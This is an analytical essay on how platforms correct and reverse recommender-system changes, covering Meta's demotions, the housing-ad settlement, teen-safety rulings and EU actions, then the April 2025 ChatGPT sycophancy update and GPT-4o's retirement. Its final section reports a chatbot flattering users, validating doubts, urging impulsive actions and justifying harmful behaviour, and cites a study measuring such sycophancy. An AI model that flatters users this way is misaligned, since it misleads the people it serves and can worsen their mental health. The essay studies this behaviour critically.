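
By these signs, the June 2022 retreat was largely justified. The demotion was hurting reliable publishers, complaints about misinformation had risen, and a milder version took its place. The end of fact-check demotions looks political, because Meta had evidence that they worked, stopped them only in the United States, and did so two weeks before a new president took office. The return of political recommendations is harder to classify. Meta had already learned from the earlier tests that many users wanted such posts, which is a good reason for a reversal but doesn't explain why the company waited until January 2025.

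Political and commercial motives also overlap. A company may give in to a politician because it fears regulation that would cost it money. To judge whether a reversal was justified, outsiders need evidence about the harm the correction was meant to reduce. If the company can't show what happened to that harm when it removed the correction, they have little reason to accept its explanation.

### Making a correction harder to undo

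An operator could produce that evidence by deciding in advance when a correction will end. To illustrate with invented numbers, Facebook could have published a rule that it would switch off the NEQ change for 5% of users, and withdraw it for everyone only if false election claims stayed below 1% of those users' views for four weeks. It would then have tested whether the change was still necessary before removing it.

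After withdrawing the correction, the operator can keep it running for a small holdout group. If that group sees much less misinformation than everyone else six months later, the reversal has done measurable harm. A holdout would understate the harm from groups like "Stop the Steal", which grow through people outside the holdout. The operator should also track the total across all users, and for friends' posts it should track their share of viewing time across the whole app.

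If an operator published every signal behind a quality score, some publishers would imitate the signals without improving their journalism. The operator can instead publish a correction's purpose, strength and end condition, and show the signals only to an outside auditor. It would also notify the auditor whenever it weakened or removed a correction, giving the date and the test results. If Facebook had been required to notify someone in this way in December 2020, it could not have left three measures off on the grounds that nobody was likely to notice.

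But the auditor should not be able to block a reversal. In 2022, a veto might have prolonged a demotion that was hurting reliable news. Strict commitments may also discourage companies from trying a correction or even studying a harm, if Chakrabarti's account of Rosen's objection is right. A fixed review date might help, because managers could approve a measure for six months without promising to keep it forever.

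All of these safeguards depend on the operator as long as they are voluntary. Researchers and journalists used to follow the most popular posts on Facebook and Instagram through CrowdTangle, a free tool that Meta owned. Meta shut the tool down in August 2024, five months before telling its ranking teams to stop demoting misinformation.

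## Ordering a correction from outside: courts and regulators

When an operator will not correct its recommender, or corrects it and later reverses the correction, a court or a regulator can intervene. Most orders so far have made the operator pay money or change parts of the app other than the feed. The clearest exception is an American settlement that required Meta to change an algorithm for housing advertisements and meet percentage targets.

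### A percentage target for housing advertisements

Suppose a landlord in Chicago pays Facebook to show an ad for a flat to adults within 20 miles, half of whom are women. Facebook can't show it to all of them, because other advertisers are bidding for the same slots. Its delivery system predicts who is likely to respond and favours those people, much as the feed favours posts that a user is likely to comment on. If the system has learned that men click on ads like this more often, it may give men 65% of the showings, even though the landlord didn't ask for that.

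The US Justice Department sued Meta over gaps of this kind in June 2022, alleging that its delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as sex and race, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. A court approved a settlement six days later. According to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the act allowed, and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System, or VRS.

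"Variance" means the difference in makeup between the audience eligible to see an advertisement and the audience that sees it. For the flat in Chicago it is 15%, because men are 50% of the eligible audience and get 65% of the showings. With more than two groups, it is the share of showings that would have to move from one group to another to make the two audiences match.

While an advertisement runs, the VRS repeatedly counts who has seen it and compares the totals with a sample of the eligible audience. If the two differ, it adjusts the advertisement's bids in later auctions to narrow the gap. Meta doesn't record users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and postal areas. It also adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them. The models that predict who will respond stay in place, but the settlement in effect added a guardrail metric that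 Meta could not relax by itself.

The two sides did not agree on the numerical targets until January 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* explains that the targets rose in stages and that an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, would check whether Meta met them. The table gives the share of advertisements whose gap was within the limit, counting only advertisements shown more than 1,000 times. The figures come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

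| Limit on the gap | Target, Jan–Apr 2023 | Result | Target, May–Aug 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods. In 2024 about one in seven advertisements still had a racial gap of more than 10%, which the settlement allowed.

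Guidehouse's results matched Meta's exactly, but it had calculated them from totals that Meta supplied. Meta had also proposed Guidehouse for the job, with the department's consent. Since the firm had no records of individual showings, it invented a set of users and advertisements and had Meta process them. The test suggested that the privacy noise made Meta's results look worse. Without noise, 54% of the invented advertisements had a racial gap of 5% or less. With noise, that share averaged 33%.

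The table begins after Meta had switched the VRS on, so it can't show how large the gaps were before. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) provides some of the missing evidence. In tests with real advertisements, the system reduced variance, but advertisers paid more for each person they reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. The researchers' own method cut advertisers' costs and showed the advertisements to more people in every group, which suggests that the extra cost was avoidable.

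They also criticise the terms of the settlement. The settlement counts showings instead of people. If Facebook shows the flat once to each of 500 women and five times to each of 100 men, the variance is zero, although five times as many women have seen it. The settlement also lets Meta close a gap by showing an advertisement less to the favoured group instead of more to the other one, and lets it apply the VRS to small advertisers only.

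Another limit is that the VRS covers only housing advertisements that advertisers themselves identify as such, according to Ebadolahi (2025) in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*. However, Meta volunteered to extend the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not require.

The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The department's case page lists five reviews, the last revised in December 2024, and has not changed since January 2025. Neither Meta nor the department seems to have announced whether the VRS kept running after the term ended. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but without the targets and the reviewer, outsiders would have trouble noticing if the gaps widened again.

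### New Mexico finds harm and leaves the ranking alone

In August 2026 a judge in New Mexico ruled on a far larger claim against Meta and refused to order changes to its ranking. The state had accused the company of misleading the public about the safety of Facebook and Instagram. In March a jury found 75,000 violations of a consumer protection law and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether the two platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights everyone shares, such as public health and safety.

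On 6 August, Judge Biedscheid of New Mexico found that Meta's platforms are "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*).

PPC Land reports that $420 million of the $567 million fund will pay for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year plan. Biedscheid cut it to five years because a longer plan would have covered harms that don't exist yet, and reduced the amounts to account for other platforms' role. With the jury's penalty, the total is $942 million. At Meta's size, a correction that reduced use by 0.2% would cost the company that much in a little over two years.

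A trial in Los Angeles that March also ended only in damages. A jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their apps and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. A damages award doesn't require the operator to change its feed, and matters to it mainly as a forecast of what thousands of similar claims might cost.

The New Mexico judge relied on an analysis of a state survey of young people, which estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. Meta's expert criticised the analysis, but the judge found the expert's own presentation of the data incomplete. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the analysis separates the effects of social media from other differences between light and heavy users. The estimate also covers social media as a whole, so it can't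 be used to determine which part of Instagram to change, or whether the ranking did more damage than the notifications.

For five years, Meta must follow several rules for accounts in New Mexico that it knows or estimates to belong to someone under 18. It must stop most notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them, and limit each of these users to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. That averages three hours a day, but a teenager could spend nine hours a day on the apps for ten days and be locked out for the rest of the month.

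Biedscheid rejected all the state's requests to change the design of Meta's algorithms. The judge called the proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable" and found that they would have interfered with Meta's business almost as much as putting it into receivership. Because ranking determines how content appears, an order to change it would probably have violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of its users' posts. The judge also ordered no changes to endless scrolling or autoplay, partly because Meta's rivals use them too.

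### Were the judge's reasons good ones?

The housing settlement shows that an order can give an algorithm an objective and measurable target. It helped that the harm was a skew in who saw the advertisements, which Meta could calculate from its own records. Those records don't show whether a teenager is depressed. Even Facebook's own large survey had found no effect of the 2018 ranking on general well-being, so an order to rank posts for well-being would have been almost impossible to enforce.

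A narrower target might have worked. An internal Meta presentation from August 2022, "Late Night Use", found that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram each week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. A court could order Meta to cut that figure to, say, 12% in New Mexico within two years and let the company choose how. It might then change the weights, the notifications or what the feed shows after midnight. But Meta would be measuring its own compliance, so the order would need a reviewer with better access than Guidehouse had. The figure could also fall because teenagers had moved to TikTok.

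In the same judgment, Biedscheid did set one numerical target, requiring Meta to improve the rate at which it detects new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% over the five years. The judge also barred Meta from recommending the account of anyone under 18 to an adult who has no connection with them. This rule applies to a different recommender from the one that ranks posts. According to an internal chat from October 2020 in the trial evidence, People You May Know, Facebook's tool for suggesting new contacts, was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules. Here the recommendation itself creates the danger, and anyone with access to the records can count the violations.

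The free-speech objection is harder to test against the housing case, because American courts give commercial advertising less protection than other speech, and because Meta agreed to the VRS, so no judge had to decide whether the government could have imposed it. The question remains open for ordinary feeds. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in a feed as protected expression, but it expressly declined to rule on feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. PPC Land reports that on 5 August 2026, the day before the New Mexico judgment, a federal judge in California found that algorithmic feeds shown to minors are not protected speech.

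Biedscheid held that Section 230 did not block the state's claim, because the claim concerned the design of the platforms and not what users had posted. A company that has to pay for harm can still choose how to arrange its feed, whereas under an order about ranking, a judge would arrange it. This difference is a reason to treat ranking as design when deciding liability and as publishing when deciding the remedy, although doing so may look inconsistent.

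The concern about rivals is the weakest of the reasons, at least for an order confined to teenagers. The judge wrote that restricting features the whole industry uses "could harm the viability of Meta and its platforms". In March 2024 Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico, or about one for every 10,000 people who now use Instagram each day worldwide. Losing all of them would barely affect Meta's business. Meta would have more reason to worry about other states copying the order. The housing settlement also bound Meta but none of its competitors, and it lasted for years without any sign of such damage. However, housing advertisements are a small part of Meta's business, and the burden fell on the advertisers.

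Biedscheid concluded that rules for features used across the industry should come from legislatures and government agencies. Some legislatures have since regulated who may use social media instead of how it works. Australia's ban on accounts for children under 16 took effect in December 2025, and France approved one for those under 15 in July 2026, but neither ban changes what the recommender shows older users.

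### The agreement with 47 states

On 18 August 2026, less than two weeks after the New Mexico judgment, four other states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. The trial was due to last until October, but it ended on 26 August, when Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The settlement was with attorneys general from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered final judgment the same day (MLex, 2026, *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval*).

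The main terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and in a summary by EPIC, an American privacy group. New Mexico did not join the settlement, so the separate judgment still applies to its teenagers.

| | New Mexico judgment | Agreement with 47 states |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent changes it |
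| Night | No notifications, 10pm–7am | The same by default, and no access from midnight to 6am unless a parent allows it |
| School hours | No notifications | No notifications by default |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden by default |
| Autoplay | No change | Users under 18 can turn it off |
| Non-personalised feed | None required | Users under 18 can choose it |
| Outside check | Refused | Independent auditor for five years |
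| Objective of the personalised feed | No change | No change |

None of the terms that the California Attorney General lists changes what the personalised feed is designed to maximise. The closest is a promise to maintain and improve Meta's existing content protections for teenagers, which affects the posts they can see but not how the system ranks the rest. A 16-year-old football fan will still get a feed that favours whatever keeps people on the app, which may include quarrels about referees, but the feed will stop after two hours.

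A time limit changes the operator's incentive for the heaviest users. Once a teenager regularly reaches the two-hour limit, a more gripping feed can't increase viewing time, though it may still produce more clicks on advertisements. But if someone spends 45 minutes a day on Instagram, Meta still has just as much to gain from another half hour.

Teenagers can't dismiss the limit, so it should reduce their use much more than TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which reduced it by 1.4%. In data from the New Mexico trial, the top 1% of the state's teenagers by time on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there. A two-hour limit would cut that by at least 59%, if their parents left it in place and they didn't open an account with a false age. New Mexico's monthly limit would cut it by 38%.

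To apply the limits, Meta has to find out who is under 18. In *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, Greene (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objects that adults will have to go through age estimation too. Greene also argues that only parents can loosen the restrictions, and that they learn a great deal about their children's online lives in the process. This could be a serious problem for a teenager who looks for help online with something they can't discuss at home.

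The term closest to the recommender itself is the non-personalised feed, but it is optional, so it has an effect only when someone chooses it. It is stronger than the European right to a feed without profiling in one respect. EPIC notes that parents can make the non-personalised feed the default on their child's account, and can also turn autoplay off by default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, says more generally that safer options protect young people best when they don't have to look for them.

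EPIC calls the commitments an improvement but points out that most resemble duties that a growing number of states already impose, and that many overlap with what Meta says its Teen Accounts offer. If so, the agreement may mainly make existing settings harder for Meta to withdraw. That has some value, at least while the judgment lasts, because Meta has reversed voluntary corrections before.

The auditor can examine Meta's records, report regularly and take concerns to the attorneys general. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the auditor will also set or approve the measures of compliance, but the public will see only summaries that leave out confidential material. The institute wants those measures to show whether the changes work in practice, not just whether Meta has made them. The only numerical performance target in the California summary is that Meta must answer 90% of teenagers'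 reports of harmful content within six hours. Meta could meet that target without reducing the amount of harmful content that teenagers see.

*Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta has six months to comply, so many teenagers may not see the new limits until early 2027. If Meta introduced the limits a month early for randomly chosen accounts, the auditor could measure their effect by comparing the two groups' sleep, mood and total time on all apps. Once everyone has the limits, those states will no longer have a comparison group.

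### What consent can reach

Jackson reports that some observers complain the states won concessions that would not have survived constitutional scrutiny if a law or a court had imposed them. The New Mexico judgment supports part of this complaint. Biedscheid refused to appoint a child safety monitor or restrict autoplay, and found that a federal children's privacy law barred the court from ordering Meta to ask children for personal data to check their age. Twenty days later, Meta agreed to an auditor, a way to turn autoplay off, and stronger age checks.

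The First Amendment limits what a judge can impose, but a company can agree to almost any change in its own ranking, and Meta had done so for housing advertisements. Free speech therefore can't fully explain why the personalised feed kept its objective. Meta may have preferred to lose some of the hours teenagers spend on its platforms rather than let outsiders influence its ranking, or the states may never have had a specific change to ask for. The New Mexico judge's criticism of vague proposals lends some support to the second explanation.

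The size of the payment doesn't seem to matter much either. The housing settlement, which changed an algorithm, carried a penalty of $115,054, or about 18 seconds of Meta's revenue at its 2025 rate, while the agreement that didn't change the feed's objective will cost the company at least $12 billion. In the housing case, the government had a statute that defined the violation and a numerical measure of it.

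### Limits that tighten if rivals join

Meta's agreement has a second stage, which depends on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent duties. If they do, the default time limit will fall to one hour and the overnight block will run from 10pm to 7am, according to the California Attorney General. Meta will also pay the states up to $5 billion more. (A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).)

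Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) explains the condition by saying that when teenagers meet restrictions on one app, "they simply move to another". The company urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. The condition puts into a contract the argument that firms would correct their systems if their rivals had to do the same.

Meta offered to pay an extra $5 billion over ten years in return for stricter limits on itself. That averages $500 million a year, or about 0.25% of its 2025 revenue. The terms are consistent with two motives. Meta might consider the sum a fair price for keeping teenagers from moving to TikTok when their time runs out, or it might have agreed because it thought the rivals would never join.

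The condition gives rivals little reason to accept, because they benefit when Meta locks teenagers out. The pressure has to come from the attorneys general, who can sue TikTok and now gain financially if it settles. California would receive $2.1 billion instead of $1.5 billion.

Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, describes this arrangement as a bounty that a corporation pays to state officials for imposing specific rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it. An attorney general is supposed to judge a rule for Snapchat by whether it would protect teenagers there, since Snapchat works differently from Instagram. The $5 billion at stake tempts them to judge it by whether it is close enough to Meta's rule to release the money. Still, if the one-hour limit is good for teenagers, a common standard would protect more of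 them than separate settlements reached years apart.

About a month after Meta's agreement, TikTok settled with Alabama. Keller says the terms sometimes copy Meta's word for word but also differ from them. Alabama gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. More than half of the state's money therefore depends on persuading others to accept a deal with the company it sued. Nobody could search or annotate the official copy of the agreement, which made it harder for outsiders to compare its terms with Meta's.

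### The European Commission and the recommender itself

European regulators already have the power that the New Mexico judge thought a court lacked, because a legislature gave it to them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and it lists changing their recommender systems as one way to do so. The same duty applies to TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, so a company can't object that the law singles it out, although the European Commission may still act against one company months before another.

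The Commission used the act against TikTok in 2024, over its TikTok Lite app. The app had launched in France and Spain that April with a rewards programme, which gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and let them exchange the points for vouchers. On 22 April the Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the programme, and TikTok suspended it two days later. TikTok also promised to withdraw the programme from the EU and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal, and in August the Commission made both promises legally binding.

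The points feature that TikTok gave up in TikTok Lite was new and had launched in only two countries. The ordinary app worked just as well without it, and anyone in Paris could open TikTok Lite and check that the points were gone. Compliance with the Amsterdam order on Meta's chronological feed was also easy to check, because users could see whether the app kept their choice of feed. A change to the main recommender would affect far more of the business and be much harder to see from outside.

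In February 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It suggested that TikTok phase out endless scrolling, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender. TikTok called this description of its service false and without merit, and said it would fight the findings.

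On 10 July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook and named the same four features, PPC Land reports. Four weeks later, the New Mexico judge restricted notifications but not the other three features.

A preliminary finding doesn't bind the company, which can inspect the Commission's evidence, reply to it, or offer commitments, as TikTok did over the rewards programme. A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be about $12 billion based on its 2025 revenue, roughly what it has guaranteed the American states over ten years.

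Biedscheid's criticism of New Mexico's proposals could also be made of a request to "adapt" a recommender. TikTok could change one weight by 1% and announce that it had complied. The Commission can be less precise at this stage than a judge writing an order, since the company may come back with a specific offer, but somebody will eventually have to decide how much change is enough.

The housing settlement set targets for the gap between the eligible audience and the audience the algorithm chose. A regulator could similarly require TikTok to keep a random group of teenagers on a non-personalised feed, and set a limit on how much more time other teenagers spend on the app after midnight. If, to use hypothetical figures, the limit were 10% and teenagers with the personalised feed spent 30% more time, TikTok would have to change its recommender's objective or weights until the gap fell to 10%.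 A rival's growth or a change in teenagers' habits would affect both groups, so neither could easily be mistaken for the effect of the recommender.

Such a target would have its own faults. If the non-personalised feed were dull, even a recommender that showed teenagers things they were glad to have seen might exceed the limit. The operator could also meet the target by making the non-personalised feed more gripping. A regulator would therefore need to specify that feed as carefully as the limit, and ask both groups how they felt about the time they had spent.

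## A chatbot trained on user approval: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter users, though no court or regulator had ordered it to. It finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give the example of a user who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". ChatGPT writes replies instead of choosing posts, so it isn't a recommender system, but OpenAI had trained it partly on what users liked.

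This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. It can do more harm than encouraging someone's plan for a bad café. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of its two accounts, that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

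### How approval ratings can reward flattery

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour, much as the weights on likes and replies shape a feed.

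Before April 2025, OpenAI had already trained updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on millions of comparisons in which users chose between two slightly different answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the chatbot's memory of past conversations and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

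The café question can illustrate how this might happen. One possible answer warns that few people like soggy cereal and suggests trying a market stall first. Another calls the idea brilliant. Suppose the honest answer earns 0.80 for quality and has a 0.45 chance of a thumbs-up, while the flattering one earns 0.50 for quality and has a 0.75 chance. If the chatbot can draw on its memory to make the praise more personal, that chance rises to 0.95. The total reward is a weighted average of quality and approval. (All these numbers are invented, as OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.)

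| Change to training | Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | **0.73** | 0.55 |
| More weight on approval | 0.4 | **0.66** | 0.60 |
| Memory | 0.2 | **0.73** | 0.59 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.66 | **0.68** |

Engineers who tested either change separately would find that training favours the honest answer, but with both changes it starts to favour the flattering one. The effect also extends beyond cafés to conversations that nobody has rated, because training changes the model's general tendencies. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

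The company's first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That should help with users who enjoy praise at first but soon tire of it, but it would do little about those who keep enjoying it, just as YouTube's satisfaction surveys do little about viewers who are happy with flat-Earth videos.

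### Favourable tests and uneasy testers

OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update and tried a handful on some users in A/B tests. A version they called HH performed best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH also did well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour.

HH did less well in OpenAI's "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but new versions did not have to pass a test for it before launch. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Managers therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few colleagues' unease, and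 they launched HH. A week later, OpenAI wrote that this had been "the wrong call".

The published accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. In that case, part of the problem was how staff passed on what they knew, and a new test would not fix that part.

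The two accounts also contain little about how often people came back. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among what its A/B tests measure, but says it launched the update because of positive signals from users who tried the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure by April 2025. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that tracking usage was controversial when OpenAI began doing it in 2023, because researchers wondered why it mattered whether people used the product.

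Even if engineers never include return rates in the reward, managers who repeatedly launch whichever version brings the most people back select for whatever makes people return, including flattery. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, replied that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and watches return rates because returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That inference is reasonable when someone returns with another spreadsheet problem, but people can also return because ChatGPT flatters them.

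It is less clear why the public disliked a version that test users had preferred. The people who complained online may have been unusual, and most users may have liked HH or not noticed the change. Screenshots also made the fault easy to see. Anyone could read the reply about soggy cereal and judge it, whereas people who see a quarrel in their feed can't tell why the software put it there. Embarrassment may therefore have led OpenAI to act faster than the social media companies.

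### What the rollback restored

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night, to reduce the worst of the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A recommender's operator could have made a more precise correction. An engineer at X can change the weight on "not interested" without retraining any model. OpenAI's reward weights have an effect only during training, so changing them does nothing for users until OpenAI trains the model again. Training also spreads their effect across a huge number of values inside the model, and no single value controls flattery.

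Restoring a saved model is quick, but it also brings back that model's faults. The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by restoring an earlier one. Hundreds of millions of people went back to a model that the company knew had a milder form of the same problem.

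Editing the system prompt avoids this trade-off, but it may only partly suppress a tendency the model learned in training. Experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted interventions might bring small improvements, but that fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI released its next default model, GPT-5, on 7 August, more than three months after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as less validating and more likely to push back against delusional thinking.

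OpenAI also promised to change its launch reviews. It would add tests for sycophancy, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. Most importantly, it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, based on testers' judgement if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The unease about HH could have blocked its launch under that rule. The rule would protect users even from a change that increases usage, unlike social media companies' guardrail metrics, which usually prevent corrections from reducing usage. OpenAI's managers would still decide when a tester's doubts were serious enough.

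It is harder to establish whether the harm fell. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't explain crises that developed throughout the spring and summer. The Human Line Project, a support group, told the Journal that most of its 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), so one would expect it to be involved in most cases.

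In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without a figure for the months before the release, nobody can tell whether that was an improvement, and some of those people would have been ill even if they had never used ChatGPT.

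### The customers who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT with "no deprecation period at all" (Willison, 2025). At the launch event, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression and that its warmth "felt... human".

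Altman announced the next day that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some customers were cancelling by then. On 12 August Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew the model again.

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to win people's approval, and some of those people then defended it. GPT-4o itself did nothing to prevent its removal, so it was not incorrigible in the sense that worries AI safety researchers. But a model can become hard to withdraw because people defend it, even if it has no goal of its own.

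Some protesters valued GPT-4o for reasons other than flattery. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work, with some expressing both. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and lost it without warning. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people objected but not how common those reasons were among ChatGPT's users.

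OpenAI then tried to limit the harm without removing GPT-4o. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This resembles a demotion, since GPT-4o remained available but handled fewer of the conversations in which it might do the most damage. The switching also took GPT-4o away when attached users probably wanted it most. In October Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users but would stay available to paying adults, at least for now.

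OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it kept to the plan. It said that newer models had become warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI was also retiring the model because it had found the potential for harm difficult to contain. By then a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and, in at least one case, a killing. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the lawsuits had pushed OpenAI to act.

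The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o, because only subscribers could choose it and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. Assuming one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. The Journal put the number of GPT-4o users at possibly hundreds of thousands. If 500,000 subscribers paying $20 a month had all cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $120 million a year in revenue.

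Some business customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers can still use a version through OpenAI's programming interface, but Wu notes that the most recent fixed version there dates from November 2024. Four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed a later version that tracked the model in ChatGPT. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users had prepared by building substitutes. In May the campaign was still asking OpenAI to restore the model or sell access to it as an extra, according to *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (#Keep4o Community, 2026).

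These customers are evidence against OpenAI's first diagnosis. Many of them had liked GPT-4o for months, so a measure of long-term satisfaction would have counted them as successes. The model may have been good for some of them. One man told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. But an operator can't tell from satisfaction alone which users its chatbot is harming, because someone whose delusion it keeps confirming may be just as pleased.

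### How much chatbots still flatter

A study in *Science* in March 2026 measured sycophancy in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and four colleagues gave the models real requests for personal advice and compared their answers with people's. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean summary of the study and its press coverage, reports that people endorsed what the user had done 39% of the time. The models did so about 88% of the time, a difference of 49 percentage points.

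English-language reports give the figure as "49% more often", which would mean a rate of only about 58%. Lee prefers percentage points because the most agreeable model, one of Meta's, reached 94%, 55 points above the human average of 39%.

The researchers also used about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing posts where most commenters had said yes. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The commenters can be wrong, and they also hear only one side, but a model with no bias towards the user should not disagree with them in the poster's favour this often. When asked about harmful or illegal behaviour, such as lying or forging documents, the models justified it 47% of the time.

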